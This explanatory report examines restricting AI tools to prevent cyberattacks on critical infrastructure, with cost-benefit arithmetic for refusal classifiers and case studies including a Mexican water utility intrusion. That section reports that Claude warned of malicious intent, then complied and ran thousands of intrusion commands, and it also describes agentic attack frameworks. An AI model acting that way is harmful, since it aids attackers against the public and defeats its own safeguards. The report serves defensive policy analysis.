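# Restricting AI tools to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure

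## Critical infrastructure, dual-use AI tools and the ways to restrict them

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers the public, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications. Computers run nearly all of these systems, so an intruder can disrupt them from a distance. General-purpose AI models can help both intruders and the engineers who try to stop them. AI developers and governments have responded with capability restrictions, which are measures that keep some or all users from getting a given kind of help from an AI tool. These range from a chatbot declining a single question to a company keeping a model for internal use only.

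*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) noted growing evidence from AI companies' own security analyses that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI counts government and law enforcement among those sectors, so an "attack on critical infrastructure" in an American announcement may be a break-in at an office rather than an attack on pumps or power lines.

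### Office computers and the computers that run the pumps

Engineers separate information technology (IT), such as ordinary office computers, from operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. According to NIST, the American standards institute, all critical infrastructures use OT. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), NIST's main guide to the subject, explains that IT manages data while OT controls the physical world. In an office, the worst outcome is usually stolen data or a delay to business. In a plant, it can be a death, a spill or wrecked machinery, and human safety comes first.

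The difference between office IT and operational technology (OT) affects how quickly anyone can fix a security weakness. Office staff can install an update and restart the machine. A plant often cannot restart its equipment without halting production, so its owner must plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the owner must test the update first. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT commonly lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Many older devices lack encryption or even password protection, and some lack the spare computing power to add them.

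A town's water utility, for example, has one network for email, bills and customer records, and another that connects the controllers for pumps and valves to the screens operators use to monitor them. An intruder who has obtained a billing clerk's password can read email, copy the customer list and lock files on the first network. He cannot start a pump, because in a well-run utility the billing computers have no direct path to the controllers. A guarded boundary lets through only the data the office needs, such as flow readings. The intruder would still have to find and cross that boundary, then understand the equipment on the other side well enough to use it.

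This is roughly what happened at Romanian Waters, the national water authority, in December 2025. Paganini's (2025) *Romanian Waters confirms cyberattack, critical water operations unaffected* reports that attackers encrypted about 1,000 computers in the central organisation and 10 of its 11 regional offices. Email, databases and workstations went down. Digital Watch's *Romania investigates large scale cyber attack on national water body* reports that the systems that manage the water kept working, staff coordinated by radio and telephone, and flood defence continued as normal. An AI-assisted intruder at a Mexican water utility also failed to get from the office network into OT, according to *AI in the Breach* by the industrial security firm Dragos.

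The boundary is less dependable than these cases make it look. OT was once isolated and ran on specialised hardware. Owners have since connected it to business systems and given staff remote access, and Stouffer and colleagues warn that this leaves it significantly less isolated. Some owners have also left control screens reachable from the public internet, so an intruder can reach them without going through the office network.

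### Dual use and uplift

A tool or piece of knowledge is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, American agencies advise infrastructure owners to search the internet for their own exposed control devices so that they can take them offline. Intruders run the same kind of search to choose victims. An AI model that explains how to interpret the results helps both, and the wording of the question may not show which of them is asking. In a 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI would highly likely add to the threat to infrastructure, particularly to poorly secured operational technology (OT), and would also help owners and software developers secure their systems.

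How much an AI tool matters to an attacker depends on its uplift, which is what the tool adds to what the user could already do by other means. If a model explains a setting no better than the manufacturer's public manual does, it gives almost no uplift to someone who would have opened the manual, even if the answer is alarming to read. It gives more to someone who would never have found or understood the manual. Uplift therefore depends on both the tool and the user, and it applies to defenders too.

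In January 2024, the NCSC sorted attackers into tiers by intent, skill and expected gain, or "uplift", from AI. For deceiving people and stealing passwords, it expected "significant uplift (from low base)" for hacktivists, opportunistic criminals and less-skilled hackers for hire, and "uplift" for states and organised crime. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the ratings are too old to measure today's tools. The sorting is still useful because a restriction can only take away uplift that a particular attacker was getting.

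### The reckless intruder, the saboteur and the extortionist

Reckless misuse is unauthorised use by someone who does not set out to cause physical harm but disregards the risk of it. An example is a person who breaks into a treatment plant's control screen to take a screenshot for friends, and changes a value to prove that the access was real. British law has a close parallel in the offence of *Unauthorised acts causing, or creating risk of, serious damage* (2015). A person commits this offence by doing something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and thereby causing or creating a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The person must also either intend the damage or be "reckless" about it.

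The closest well-documented cases are the pro-Russia hacktivist groups that American agencies and more than 20 partners described in December 2025. According to the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, the groups mainly seek notoriety and attack whatever is easy to reach, so their attacks tend to be haphazard and cause unanticipated damage. The full advisory, FBI, CISA, NSA and partners' *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, adds that the groups often misunderstand the processes they disrupt and cannot reliably estimate the effect. The most common result was that operators temporarily lost their view of a process and had to manage it by hand. Nobody had been hurt, but attacks on occupied factories showed "a lack of consideration for human safety". These groups only partly fit the definition, since the agencies also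 saw them cause damage on purpose.

There is reason to expect a restriction to work best on people like this, because they have little skill of their own. A refusal may leave them with no alternative, and someone who picks targets by convenience may well give up when the first attempt becomes harder. But the same advisory describes their methods as cheap, unsophisticated and easy to copy, and a model's refusal would not stop an intruder who can use those methods without AI.

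State saboteurs want to cause physical damage. A 2015 attack cut power to part of Ukraine and affected 250,000 people, and ASIS's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports the Polish prime minister's statement that his country had stopped a major attack on its energy grid in December 2025. State intrusions are also frequent. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, linked about 75% of them to state actors in a lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. States also spy, so would-be saboteurs presumably account for a smaller share. A government-backed team can wait, hire specialists and adapt or build its own models, so refusals by a public chatbot probably do little more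 than delay it. Restricting its access to the strongest models or to AI chips is more likely to make a difference.

The extortionists who attacked Romanian Waters left a note demanding contact within seven days, and they did not need to touch a valve to make that demand. The NCSC expects extortionists to make more use of AI, and warned of AI-powered ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) on UK infrastructure by 2028, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*. A model that refuses to discuss pump controllers would not prevent this kind of extortion. To hinder it, a restriction would have to cover help with breaking into ordinary office networks, where attackers' questions overlap most with the daily work of IT security staff.

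Real groups do not always fit these types. *No Christmas peace in cyberspace in December*, by the Estonian state cyber authority RIA, reports that Danish intelligence attributed a late-2024 attack on a local water company to the hacktivist group Z-Pentest. Some of Z-Pentest's members came from an older group. The FBI, CISA, NSA and partners assessed that Russian military intelligence had probably helped create that older group. An amateur with a sponsor may have other sources of help when a chatbot refuses.

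### The kinds of restriction

| Restriction | What it is | Who can impose it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | The developer trains the model to decline certain kinds of request. | The developer | Before release, with effect in every later conversation |
| Safety classifier | A smaller AI system checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. | The developer, or another company that runs the model for customers | At the moment of use |
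| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked face fewer restrictions. | The developer or the company running the model, sometimes with a government's help | Before the user gets the fuller service |
| Withholding a model | The developer keeps a model private or gives it only to chosen organisations. | The developer, or a government with the legal power to stop a release | Before the public has the model |
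| Taking down published code | The author or a hosting site removes a tool from public download. | The author, the hosting site or a court | After publication |
| Export controls | A government bans or licenses the transfer of chips, software or models to certain countries or buyers. | Governments | Before the transfer |

Most of these restrictions are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions that had begun to make such practices legally required. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

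What the operator of a restriction needs to know depends on where the restriction applies. Withholding a model requires no judgement about individual requests, but it denies the model to water engineers as well as attackers. A classifier leaves the model available to everyone but has to judge each request, so it makes mistakes. Some are false positives, which are legitimate requests that the classifier blocks. Developers deliberately accept some of these by setting a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The classifier can also miss harmful requests, for example when a user jailbreaks the model by prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards. Vetted access is meant to narrow the safety margin for people who can show who they are and why they are asking.

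Open-weight models are one of two kinds of software that fit this scheme badly. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's supervision. The developer of a hosted model can add a classifier after release or close a user's account. Once an open-weight model has been downloaded, its developer can't do either to control that copy, and can't recall it. The copy keeps its training to refuse, but anyone who has it can train it further, which may weaken that safeguard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) places the main responsibility for building in safeguards on the developers of such models, and argues that misuse is too complex for any single organisation to solve. Open-weight models also make it easy for a blocked user to switch to another model, tool or source that gives the same help, which is called substitution.

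An agentic offensive framework is software that uses language models to plan and carry out stages of an intrusion. It passes the model's output to other programs, returns the results to the model and continues, whereas a chatbot gives its user an answer to act on. Many such frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) describes them as testing platforms that have turned up in real attacks. People still choose the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which also notes that one framework, ARTEX, disappeared from its public code site in October 2026, about three months after its release.

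CISA, the American cyber defence agency, reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks, some at critical infrastructure organisations. (The alert calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires American agencies to use that term.) CISA did not report that any of the intruders had reached OT. It assessed that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they exploit. If that is right, successfully restricting the frameworks would lead to fewer and slower intrusions of the same kinds as before. Restrictions can target a framework's code or the model it calls, but neither approach is much use once an attacker has copies of both.

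### What a restriction prevents and what it costs

The value of a restriction depends on how much harm it prevents that would otherwise have occurred. A developer can count blocked requests, but that count includes requests from students, engineers and curious people, and it does not show what attackers did next. A restriction prevents less harm if attackers can switch to a substitute or if the tool would have added little to what they could already do, and none if they did not need the blocked help.

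It also matters how much a restriction hinders defenders, and which ones. Private companies own and run much of the infrastructure, so there is no single official list of the people who defend it, and an AI provider cannot easily tell a small utility's only technician from someone pretending to be one. If defenders get help late or not at all, weaknesses stay open for longer in equipment that is already slow to repair. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a large share of systems to fall behind the threat while others kept pace. A restriction that hinders the defenders of systems that are falling behind can leave the public less safe, even if it also stops some attackers.

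Both quantities are hard to observe, and policymakers will have to act before good measurements exist. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

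## Weighing many harmless users against a few attackers

The usual case against making AI models refuse hacking questions begins with who asks them. Students, programmers, network administrators and hired security testers ask most of them, and attackers ask a few. This benign-majority argument has four steps:

1. Most people who ask for a given kind of help mean no harm.
2. The wording of a request does not show whether the person behind it does.
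3. An attacker who meets a refusal can get the same help elsewhere.
4. Blocking the request therefore burdens many people and stops few attacks.

Security professionals sent the Trump administration an open letter in June 2026, after it restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models from the AI developer Anthropic. They argued that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers, and that a problem Amazon researchers had flagged also existed in other leading models, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed within days. Anthropic has since made Fable 5 available again.

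### How well the premises hold

Few people dispute that most users are harmless, but the harmless share depends on how broadly one defines the kind of help requested. Nearly everyone who asks a model to find mistakes in a piece of code wants to fix them. The share is presumably lower among people who ask how to hide an intrusion from a company's security staff. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how often a request comes up in legitimate work and treating rarity as a weak sign of malice. The sign is weak because many legitimate tasks, such as periodic security updates, are also rare.

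The wording of a single request usually doesn't reveal the user's intent. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a network. That person may be a criminal or may have been hired to find the network's weak points, and the developer often lacks the context to tell. Anthropic likewise says that legitimate penetration testing differs from the harmful kind in who does it and with whose permission. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request with an openly malicious introduction but complied when the introduction was removed, so this kind of filter mainly catches attackers who state their intent. A provider has more evidence of intent if it has checked the user's identity or can review a month of requests.

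The argument depends mostly on the claim that attackers can get the help elsewhere. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines a similar claim about AI research. It considers whether publishing the research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The paper uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by working it out or getting it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less harm the publication does. An attacker must also be able to understand and apply the research. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it. If the publication includes ready-made code, the zone can extend to people with hardly any skill.

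Information that is available to an intelligence service may still be out of reach for an amateur. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, since they are the hardest to affect and there are many others.

They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons that way, everyone publishes, so they want researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". An AI developer can make the same excuse about its competitors. One developer may indeed achieve little alone, but the excuse is weaker for a government that can apply one rule to many developers at once.

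Anthropic applies the availability test to each capability separately. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and objects less to it finding flaws that they can. Which flaws fall into each group changes over time. In Anthropic's example, help with finding one notorious flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it. Now that every scanner detects the flaw, the same help gives an attacker nothing extra.

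### Earlier disputes over software flaws and hacking tools

Security researchers had this argument long before chatbots. In 2001 a series of worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, caused billions of dollars of damage. Culp (2001), of Microsoft, wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that the people who wrote the worms had needed help and that the security community had provided it by publishing "blueprints for building these weapons". Two months earlier, Levy (2001) had argued in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* that revealing the details of a flaw gives everyone a chance to fix it. Bruce Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001) called this the classic debate of "bug secrecy vs. full disclosure". The common practice became a compromise in which whoever finds a flaw warns the software maker first and publishes later.

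The same question arose about Metasploit, a free collection of working attack programs, begun in 2003, that testers run against their own or their clients' systems. Its founder, HD Moore, told Greenemeier (2006), in *Q&A*, that without such code administrators "have to blindly trust" that a software fix, or patch, has worked. He usually waited for the patch before publishing an attack, but made exceptions when a vendor was slow.

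When Metasploit was almost ten years old, TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* found security experts still divided over it. David Litchfield, a researcher, said attackers would write their own tools anyway, so a ban would leave only defenders without them. Pete Lindstrom, an analyst, accepted that an organisation could lower its own risk by testing itself with Metasploit, but argued that the combined risk to everyone still rose because attackers could strike before most organisations had patched. If he was right, even a large number of satisfied defenders would not show that the tool made the public safer. Marcus Ranum, a security executive, had once been sure that Metasploit increased risk, but had come to think it might also force owners to harden their systems. He doubted that even days of analysis would settle the question.

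Litchfield had also changed his views on publication. A demonstration he had presented at a conference became the basis of a 2003 worm that hit 75,000 systems, even though a patch was available.

Researchers later measured some of the effects in dispute. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began earlier and spread to more of the target population, but the total volume of attacks was no higher. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. Patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, perhaps because the patch showed attackers where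 to look.

The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), which used data from nearly 500 organisations, reports the numbers least favourable to openness. When attack code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also took longer to fix those flaws, averaging 63 days against 53 for other flaws. Exploited flaws with public attack code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as exploited flaws without it.

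That last figure probably exaggerates what withholding exploit code would achieve, because people tend to write code for the flaws most worth attacking. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, on an earlier report in the same series, raised the possibility that published code helps defenders notice attacks because signatures for their detection software become available sooner. The 2021 report is evidence against this, since it found that signatures arrived later when the code came out early. But attackers often manage without public code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that about two-thirds of the exploitations observed in the 2021 data had no known published code, although many attacks do not need exploit code at all.

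It is also unclear who benefited from the public tools. In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for traces of Metasploit in four years of records from decoy computers in about 30 countries. They expected to find novices, but use of a new attack module peaked within a day or two of its release and then fell, which they took as a sign of organised groups watching for releases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, to separate Metasploit from other traffic, they mostly kept activity that peaked within five days of a release, and so would have discarded a slower spread among novices.

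These precedents support letting the software maker repair a flaw before anyone publishes working attack code. They give much weaker support to having an AI model answer every hacking question. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders because a patch is usually quick to write, removes the flaw completely and can install itself over the internet. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete fix was to give up the master-key system, one building at a time. Flaws in much OT are similarly hard to fix completely.

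Publishing a security flaw informs defenders and attackers at the same time, but a chatbot's answer goes only to the person who asked. If that person is an attacker, defenders learn nothing from it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI provider receives 1,000,000 requests for some kind of security help, and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 999,000 legitimate ones. The provider's safety classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones:

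- Malicious requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Legitimate requests blocked: 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

The classifier catches nearly every attacker, but it blocks about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

People find this surprising because they tend to ignore how rare the thing they are looking for is, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for alarms that detect intruders on a computer network. He assumed a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If an alarm caught every intrusion and went off wrongly for 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. If it went off wrongly for 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He concluded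 that the false-alarm rate, rather than the share of intrusions caught, limits how useful such a system can be.

The same is true of the hypothetical classifier. Raising its catch rate from 99% to 100% would stop ten more malicious requests, while cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would spare about 45,000 legitimate users.

A provider does not have to act on a single alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless, and proposes policies of waiting before responding. In the example, a user whose request sets off the classifier has about a 2% chance of being malicious. If a second request also sets it off, the chance rises to about 28%, and after a third it is nearly 89%. But this calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, and they often aren't.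 For example, a penetration tester who makes similar requests every working day may set it off every time.

### When blocking is worth its cost

The ratio of 50 to 1 cannot decide whether to block, because it treats a thwarted attack and an annoyed programmer as equally important. The provider also needs to know how much each matters. Blocking pays when

990 × *s* × *H* > 49,950 × *c*

where *s* is the chance that a block prevents an attack, *H* is the harm per attack and *c* is the cost of each wrong block. If the attacker switches to another model or would have failed anyway, the block prevents nothing, so both possibilities lower *s*.

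Suppose *c* is $20, for a few minutes of a technician's time. The wrong blocks then cost a total of $999,000. If *s* is 0.1, the classifier prevents 99 attacks, and blocking is worthwhile when *H* is more than about $10,100. If *s* is 0.01, it prevents about ten, and *H* must exceed about $101,000. The table extends the calculation to a more precise classifier and to a developer that withholds the model from everyone, again at $20 for each unanswered legitimate request.

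| Chance that a block prevents the attack | Break-even harm, 5% wrongly blocked | Break-even harm, 0.5% wrongly blocked | Break-even harm, model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10,100 | $1,010 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $101,000 | $10,100 | $2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.01 million | $101,000 | $20 million |

The fact that most users are harmless is therefore not enough to decide whether to restrict a tool. An attack on critical infrastructure can easily do $101,000 of damage. Restoring the 1,000 or so computers that attackers encrypted at Romanian Waters would have cost that much at only $101 each. High stakes can justify blocking 50 legitimate requests to stop one malicious one. But if 999 of every 1,000 blocked attackers carry on with another tool, the average attack must do over $1 million of harm for the same classifier to be worth using.

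The answer also depends on who is deciding, because a restriction that makes little sense for one developer can make sense as a rule for all of them. If one developer blocks a request alone, *s* may be 0.01 because its competitors will answer it. If all the main developers blocked the same request, *s* might be 0.1, and the harm needed to justify blocking would fall by nine-tenths.

The example treats each malicious request as a separate attack, which overstates the classifier's benefit. If an attack takes 20 requests, the 990 blocked requests belong to about 50 attacks, and the break-even harm at *s* = 0.1 rises from $10,100 to about $202,000. But someone refused 20 times is probably more likely to give up than someone refused once.

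Anderljung and Hazell published a general form of this reasoning, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly a restriction affects each of them. (Their verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio is upside down compared with their equation, which puts the effect on misuse on top.) With the invented numbers, there is one malicious request for every 999 legitimate ones, and the classifier is 19.8 times as likely to block a malicious request as a legitimate one. Blocking pays when

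(1 ÷ 999) × 19.8 × (*H* ÷ *c*) × *s* > 1

which is the same rule as before.

Anderljung and Hazell expect capability restrictions to do badly in many cases when the harm to legitimate users is weighed against the attacks prevented. A restriction acts long before any harm occurs, when the developer knows little about what the user will do. The police and the owner of the target usually know more by the time they act. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think restrictions are warranted when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and the capability can be restricted in a targeted way.

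They apply this to tools that can design new poisons and to AI-written phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal information. They favour restricting the poison-design tools because the harm can be severe and it is hard to protect people afterwards. For phishing, they think better filtering of incoming messages may work best, since a model can hardly distinguish a phishing message from a marketing email. An attack on a power or water company resembles both cases. Its early stages look like ordinary IT work, and the company has ways to catch an intruder in its office network. Once the intruder can control physical equipment, there may be little time to stop him. The case for blocking AI help is therefore stronger for the physical equipment than for the office network.

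Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional, which leaves out much of what reckless intruders do. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could extend to negligent users, and mention a graduate student who released a worm he thought was harmless and found it far more virulent than he expected. The decision rule already covers such people, because *H* counts unintended harm too.

### Labour as well as knowledge

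A model connected to an agentic offensive framework can do much of an attacker's work as well as give instructions. The claim that attackers can get the same help elsewhere leaves this out, because it treats a model like a library, which only provides instructions. Cox (2026), in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, reports the FBI's statement that the framework ARTEX can complete an entire intrusion in a few hours. Jiwoo Jung, who hosts a copy of ARTEX, told Cox that steps that used to take a skilled operator days take hours with such tools.

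Restricting an AI tool can prevent attacks even if the tool teaches the attacker nothing. Suppose a criminal can break into two companies a month by hand and 20 with an AI agent, using only methods he already knows. Taking away the agent prevents 18 intrusions a month, unless he finds another agent. A public manual would not replace the agent, because it would not save him time. Defenders of the benign-majority argument have to show that an attacker can get the same work done elsewhere at a similar price, which is harder than showing that the information is public.

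After ARTEX's author withdrew it, several people kept distributing copies. One of them, who goes by Racem, told Cox that deleting his copy would remove the maintained version and its fixes, "not the capability". ARTEX still needs a model to run, and its users can choose models from several developers. If one developer refuses to let its model run intrusions, attackers therefore lose only the advantage that model has over the next best one they can get. That advantage may be large for the strongest models and close to nothing for the rest.

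Defenders also need labour. Racem also said that ARTEX automates much of the manual work of a penetration test, "which is why it is useful". A small utility with one technician would probably benefit more from an agent that checks its systems than from another explanation of how to check them. Linder and colleagues suggest that a provider could let a model give guidance or write code but forbid it to carry out the actions itself. This would deny attackers the labour while leaving the knowledge available to everyone. It would also deny that labour to the most short-staffed defenders, so *c* would be higher for them than for a large company with its own security team.

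### Average harm and rare disasters

An average value for *H* can mislead in either direction. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose 989 of the 990 blocked attackers would have done negligible damage and one would have done $100 million. The average is then about $101,000, just enough to justify blocking when *s* is 0.01. But an investigator who followed up 50 of them would most likely find no significant harm, and might conclude that the classifier was a waste of money.

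The possibility of a disaster does not always justify blocking, though, because the attackers who could cause one may be the hardest to stop. Suppose 900 of the blocked attackers are amateurs who would each do $5,000 of damage, and a block stops one in five of them. The other 90 are professionals who would each do $1 million of damage, and a block stops one in 1,000. The classifier prevents $900,000 of harm by the amateurs and $90,000 by the professionals, for a total of $990,000, which is slightly less than the $999,000 that the wrong blocks cost. Multiplying the average *s* by the average *H* for all 990 attackers would give a benefit of about $17 million. A provider should therefore estimate *s* and *H* for each kind of attacker and add up the results.

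Reckless amateurs may be an exception to this pattern. A refusal is more likely to stop them than to stop most attackers, and they could still cause a disaster by accident.

Wrong blocks can also lead to rare disasters. Most of the 49,950 legitimate users lose a few minutes, but one may be a technician who needed the answer to close a gap in a water plant's remote access, and an intruder may exploit the gap first. If that caused $100 million of damage, the average cost of a wrong block would rise from $20 to about $2,020, and the harm needed to justify blocking would rise about a hundredfold.

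## Estimating what AI adds to an attack on infrastructure

To estimate uplift, an investigator has to compare what an attacker achieves with an AI tool and without it, but only one of those outcomes ever happens. For a group of attackers over a given period, one way to write the estimate is

uplift = (*n*₁ × *p*₁ × *H*₁) − (*n*₀ × *p*₀ × *H*₀)

where *n* is the number of organisations they try to break into, *p* is the chance of success at each, and *H* is the average harm that a success causes. The subscript 1 means with AI, and 0 means without it.

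Uplift limits *s*, the chance that a block prevents an attack. Suppose a group carries out ten equally harmful attacks using AI and would have carried out eight without it. Even a perfect restriction, with no substitute available, would prevent only two of them, so *s* cannot exceed 0.2.

Investigators reconstructing an incident can see what happened with AI but have to guess what would have happened without it. Researchers can measure the difference by testing the same task with and without a model, but only on a network where an attack would do no real harm. So far, AI agents have moved industrial equipment in laboratory tests of attacks on operational technology (OT), but the intruder in the best-documented real case never got past the office network.

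### The intrusion at the Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government bodies using two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One of the victims was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to study those related to the utility.

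According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and executed thousands of commands. Schneier notes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Anthropic later banned the accounts involved.

The intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the industrial equipment. Although the intruder had given it no information about industrial systems, Claude recognised what the server was, rated it as a valuable target and looked for a way in, but the attempt to enter it failed. Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had breached the industrial equipment. It also found that the intruder had not initially aimed to attack that equipment and showed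 no meaningful knowledge of it.

Dragos based this account on more than 350 artifacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of one program, which combined techniques that were already public. The GPT models mainly processed stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

The Mexican case provides better evidence than earlier cases because outsiders recovered the operational record. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) contrasts it with the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic had detected that campaign only through its own monitoring, and independent researchers disputed its account. The Mexican record contained 1,088 instructions from the attacker, which led AI to carry out 5,317 commands, or about five for each instruction.

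Check Point Research attributes the attack to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes it to a small group. The difference affects the estimate because the AI saved more labour per person if one person did all the work.

### No new capability, but less time and skill

Dragos found that current AI models do not give attackers any new capability specific to operational technology (OT), but do reduce the time and skill an attacker needs to find OT and try to reach it. In the Monterrey case, the intruder had identified the industrial server within hours of entering the office network, and Dragos says that mapping a network by hand takes considerably longer. Claude also built and revised tools in hours, work that would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

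The two conclusions are compatible because they measure uplift against different baselines. The first baseline is what skilled attackers can already do. An OT specialist would have recognised the server without help, so Claude's observation would have given them almost no uplift. The second is what this intruder could have done without AI. Someone with no knowledge of OT would probably have copied the customer records and left, so the whole attempt on the industrial systems was probably uplift.

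However, the uplift led only to an attempt, which did not harm the water supply. Ari Ben Am, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology" knowledge. The Monterrey case supports his claim for finding a target, but not for later stages, such as understanding the equipment well enough to disrupt it, because the intruder never got that far.

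It is also hard to estimate how much AI contributed to the office intrusion. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work, but that the attackers got into several of the victim organisations manually. The attackers therefore had some skill of their own and might have stolen from some of the nine organisations without AI, though probably more slowly.

An earlier case shows how much the kind of help AI gives attackers has changed. In October 2024, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* described accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers, a group that American officials associate with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group had attacked industrial controllers at water utilities, and the accounts had used ChatGPT to research industrial devices and get help with code. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT gave the group no new capability, only limited, incremental help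 that it could have got from public tools without AI.

That judgement may have been correct for 2024, but OpenAI was assessing its own product and could see only the group's conversations, not what its members did with the answers. The comparison with public tools is also less suitable for a model that carries out thousands of commands than for one that answers questions.

### The official warnings of November and December 2026

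Several government agencies have warned about AI-assisted attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors affected (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). CISA issued a warning on 30 November, and the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December.

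| Warning | Organisations affected | How it describes the amount |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 24 November | Organisations in several sectors | "A marked rise" since September |
| CISA, 30 November | US federal agencies; state, local, tribal and territorial governments; critical infrastructure organisations | "Numerous incidents" |
| FBI, 5 December | Organisations worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement | Campaigns since at least October |

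Nobody can calculate a rate from these descriptions. "Numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred, and none of the three separates a power company from a city council. The activity the FBI describes mostly involves logins, web applications and cloud services, which suggests office IT rather than OT.

In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, supported the response to 337 incidents and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin. But these published totals cover cyberattacks of every kind, and the year ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC says began in September.

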